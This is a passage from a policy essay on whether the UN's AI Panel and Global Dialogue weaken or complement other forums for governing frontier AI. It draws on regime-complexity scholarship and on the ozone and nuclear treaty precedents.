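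China has more reason to use the excuse. It calls the UN the main channel for AI governance, and it did not join the Finnish and Norwegian appeal. If Chinese negotiators turned down an American proposal on inspections because only the UN should decide such things, that would be the first solid evidence for the claim. The United States could do the reverse and refuse to discuss incidents at the UN because it already discusses them with Beijing. Political scientists call this forum shopping. Karen Alter and Sophie Meunier, in *The Politics of International Regime Complexity* (2009), treat it as a normal result of having several institutions with overlapping remits. Countries could still do it if the Dialogue closed, because many other forums would remain.

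### Does it compete for the same people?

The Dialogue adds to a crowded calendar. Between 15 June and 25 July 2026, governments could attend seven events: the G7 summit in France, an American summit on AI supply chains, the Dialogue, the AI for Good summit, a UN forum on the information society, China's AI conference in Shanghai and a series of Asia-Pacific meetings on digital policy. Three of them overlapped in Geneva. The second Dialogue, the Swiss summit and the UN review follow in 2027. Jahangir and Hendrix add that Britain plans to make AI central to its G20 presidency that year, and that Japan wants to host an AI summit "at the earliest opportunity".

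A small foreign ministry may have to choose which events to attend, and the three people it could send may also be writing the country's AI law. In *The Power and Peril of International Regime Complexity* (2009), Daniel Drezner argued that overlapping institutions tend to favour powerful states, partly because those states have enough lawyers and diplomats to work in all of them. An extra forum is therefore the greatest burden for the countries that the UN wants to include.

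The Dialogue adds little to this load, however, since it takes only two days a year plus consultations. For countries that the G7 does not invite, it may be the meeting most worth keeping. The Panel takes few people away from frontier safety because few of its members work in that field. Bengio is the main exception. He leads both the Panel and the Safety Report, so working on the Panel's findings about schools takes time he could spend on loss of control.

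Competition among UN agencies may do more harm. Oweke writes that agencies compete for mandates and donations, that they lobby governments to take positions that strengthen their own role at another agency's expense, and that some give self-serving advice about rules and procedure. Agencies can do this without a forum for every country, but a new subject encourages it when no agency is clearly responsible for that subject.

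### The stronger forum that did not exist

The UN can only have weakened work on frontier risk if a stronger forum would otherwise have done that work. The summits are the most obvious such forum, but ministers let the Seoul plan for danger thresholds lapse six months before the General Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue. The network of public testing institutes works on methods and has no Chinese member. The incident channel between the United States and China dates only from September 2026. None of these forums was setting common thresholds or verifying promises when the UN bodies began, and none is known to have given up such work because of them.

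Overlap between institutions may even help. In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), Robert Keohane and David Victor studied the many institutions that deal with climate change. They concluded that when governments' interests diverge and nobody knows which policies will work, a loose set of institutions can be more flexible and adaptable than a single comprehensive treaty. They also warned that loosely linked institutions can contradict each other and block progress. Governments disagree about AI at least as much as they do about climate change, and the technology changes faster.

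In such an arrangement, the UN would link other people's work. EJIL: Talk! describes the Dialogue as a "potentially connective space" in which governments can compare and contest the approaches of the G7, the OECD and others. An expert in the Brookings discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues likened the UN to the conductor of an orchestra. That comparison overstates the UN's role, because the two best-equipped players have not agreed to follow it.

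Aneja and Gupta have a different complaint. They point out that researchers and campaigners had already documented many of AI's harms in older forums, and that the main need now is to act on this evidence. They are right that another forum does little by itself, but it can be ineffective without weakening other work.

The UN could still weaken work on frontier risk later. Suppose the United States and China agree on which failures each must report to the other, and the UN then sets up its own scheme with a looser definition. A company that wanted to hide an embarrassing failure could choose the UN's scheme and claim to be following international practice. The Dialogue can avoid this by adopting terms that already work elsewhere.

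### Who is outside the smaller forums

The usual argument for universal membership starts with the number of countries left out. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, states on its website that 118 countries are "absent from major AI governance discussions". UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) is more exact, attributing the figure to the UN advisory body's count, which covers seven initiatives from 2019 to 2024.

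The number therefore predates the Paris and New Delhi summits and the UN bodies. It is now out of date, partly because of the Dialogue. By that count, 118 of the UN's 193 members were outside every initiative, which leaves 75 that were in at least one. Even if all 75 came to Geneva, at least 88 of the 163 government delegations there must have come from the other 118. Most of those 118 countries therefore attended, although attending a meeting is a weaker form of participation than signing an agreement.

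UNCTAD's reasons for including them have held up better than the number. A large country can try to regulate a technology company, but a small one may have to accept others' decisions. UNCTAD gives the example of CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty software update crashed about 8.5 million computers worldwide in July 2024. No AI agent was involved, but the incident shows how one supplier's mistake can disrupt public services in countries that had no part in overseeing that supplier.

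This argument supports universal membership most strongly for incident reporting, because governments need help from the countries where a failure does damage to notice and contain it, and those could be any countries. To limit what developers do, governments mainly need the few countries where the developers are. Malawi's signature on an agreement to test frontier models would not change what OpenAI releases. Universal membership would become more useful for limits on training if developers started moving large computing clusters to countries that had not agreed to those limits.

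The UN also offers some continuity. The summits changed subject with each host, but no host can rewrite the General Assembly resolution that sets the UN bodies' remit. This continuity is limited, because the Dialogue's Co-Chairs change every year and can set different priorities, and no meeting after May 2027 has a date.

### Legitimacy without the leading AI powers

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the General Assembly in September that AI needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Governments are more likely to accept and enforce rules they helped write. The benefit is less clear if the United States and China stay away.

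The treaty banning nuclear weapons is a discouraging example. In 2017, 122 states adopted it, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it or given up its arsenal because of it. Its supporters hope it will gradually make the weapons less acceptable. That may happen, but frontier AI is moving too quickly to rely on such a gradual change. The experts in the Brookings discussion did not expect substantive results on AI from the General Assembly unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues, such as how to respond to incidents involving models that anyone can download.

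Legitimacy still has some value without the two powers. Governments that agree on a standard can use it when they buy AI systems or decide what may enter their markets, as the Strategic Foresight Group proposed in Geneva. Some governments also have minerals to bargain with. Jahangir and Hendrix report that the Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Africa both linked AI to their critical minerals in September, and the Congolese prime minister named cobalt. But these governments want a larger share of the industry, and have not offered to withhold minerals for the sake of safety.

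Legitimacy would matter most if the United States and China reached an agreement and needed other countries to observe it. Pakistan's foreign minister told the Security Council that his country took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but added that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". India's foreign minister defended each nation's right to develop its own models according to its own goals. An agreement that the two powers wrote alone and then presented to everyone else would probably draw both objections.

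### Who should agree first?

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued for starting with a small group of states in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). The states most willing to cooperate can then set demanding terms that later members have to accept. Reluctant states weaken the terms if they join at the start and help write them.

The governments most willing to accept demanding terms on AI are not the ones with the technology. Finland and Norway can set such terms for each other, but the United States has little reason to join their group. By contrast, in the two best-known precedents, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, at least one leading producer pushed for an agreement.

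| | Ozone layer | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | A few dozen chemical companies at most | Five states by 1964 | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese |
| What inspectors can count | Tonnes made and traded | Uranium, plutonium and the plants that process them | Computing power, but not copies of a model |
| What came first at the UN | A framework convention without cuts, 1985 | An Assembly resolution asking for a treaty, 1961 | The Panel and the Dialogue, 2025 |
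| Who settled the hard terms | Mainly large producing and consuming countries, 1987 | Mainly the United States and the Soviet Union, 1967–68 | Nobody yet |
| What attracted other countries | Trade limits, extra time and money | Civilian nuclear technology and a promise to pursue disarmament | Perhaps training, computing power and market access |

The Montreal Protocol is the more encouraging of the two. Two dozen countries signed it in September 1987, before scientists had established what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica. The negotiators faced the choice the Panel describes for AI, between acting early and waiting for proof. They agreed on partial cuts and a review at least every four years, based on expert assessments. Governments could then tighten the cuts for substances already covered without ratifying a new treaty. The Panel's annual report could serve a similar purpose to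 those assessments if there were an AI agreement to tighten.

Large developing countries held back from the Montreal Protocol at first. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after richer governments had set up a fund to help pay for phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals. By 2009 every UN member had ratified the protocol. That history supports a bargain in which rich countries pay for AI training and computing power in return for cooperation on safety.

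But chemical companies could sell substitutes for the substances they gave up, while AI developers have no safer product that is equally capable. The protocol also took effect only once countries with two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so that countries that cut production would not be acting alone. The same rule applied to AI computing power would give the United States a veto, because it has three quarters of the total.

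The nuclear treaty, like AI, involved a rivalry between two powers, and scientists helped get them to talk. Gardels credits the Pugwash conferences, where about 30 scientists from East and West first met in 1957, with helping to bring about the treaty and several other arms control agreements. The Chinese and Western AI scientists who met in Venice in 2024 are deliberately trying to do something similar.

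However, the nuclear treaty mainly stops other countries from getting what five states already had. The United States and China might like an AI agreement of that kind, for instance one that kept dangerous models away from terrorists, but it would not address the risk that one of their own companies loses control of a system. It would also revive an old grievance, since India has long called the nuclear treaty discriminatory. India and Pakistan never joined it, and both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Inspection would be harder for AI, because a state needs large plants to make bomb material but can copy a finished model onto a few disks.

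In both precedents, a UN process opened the subject to many countries, a smaller number of governments with the technology settled the hardest terms, and other countries won concessions before they joined. For AI, this could mean that the United States and China work out when their incident channel requires an alert, and that the General Assembly then invites other governments to adopt the same terms and offers help to those that need it. The UN can prepare for that later step, but it cannot make the two powers agree on the terms. Speed is also a problem. The ozone negotiators took 30 months to get from the framework convention to the first agreed cuts. At the pace given in the Panel's first report, the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete would double at least four times in that period.
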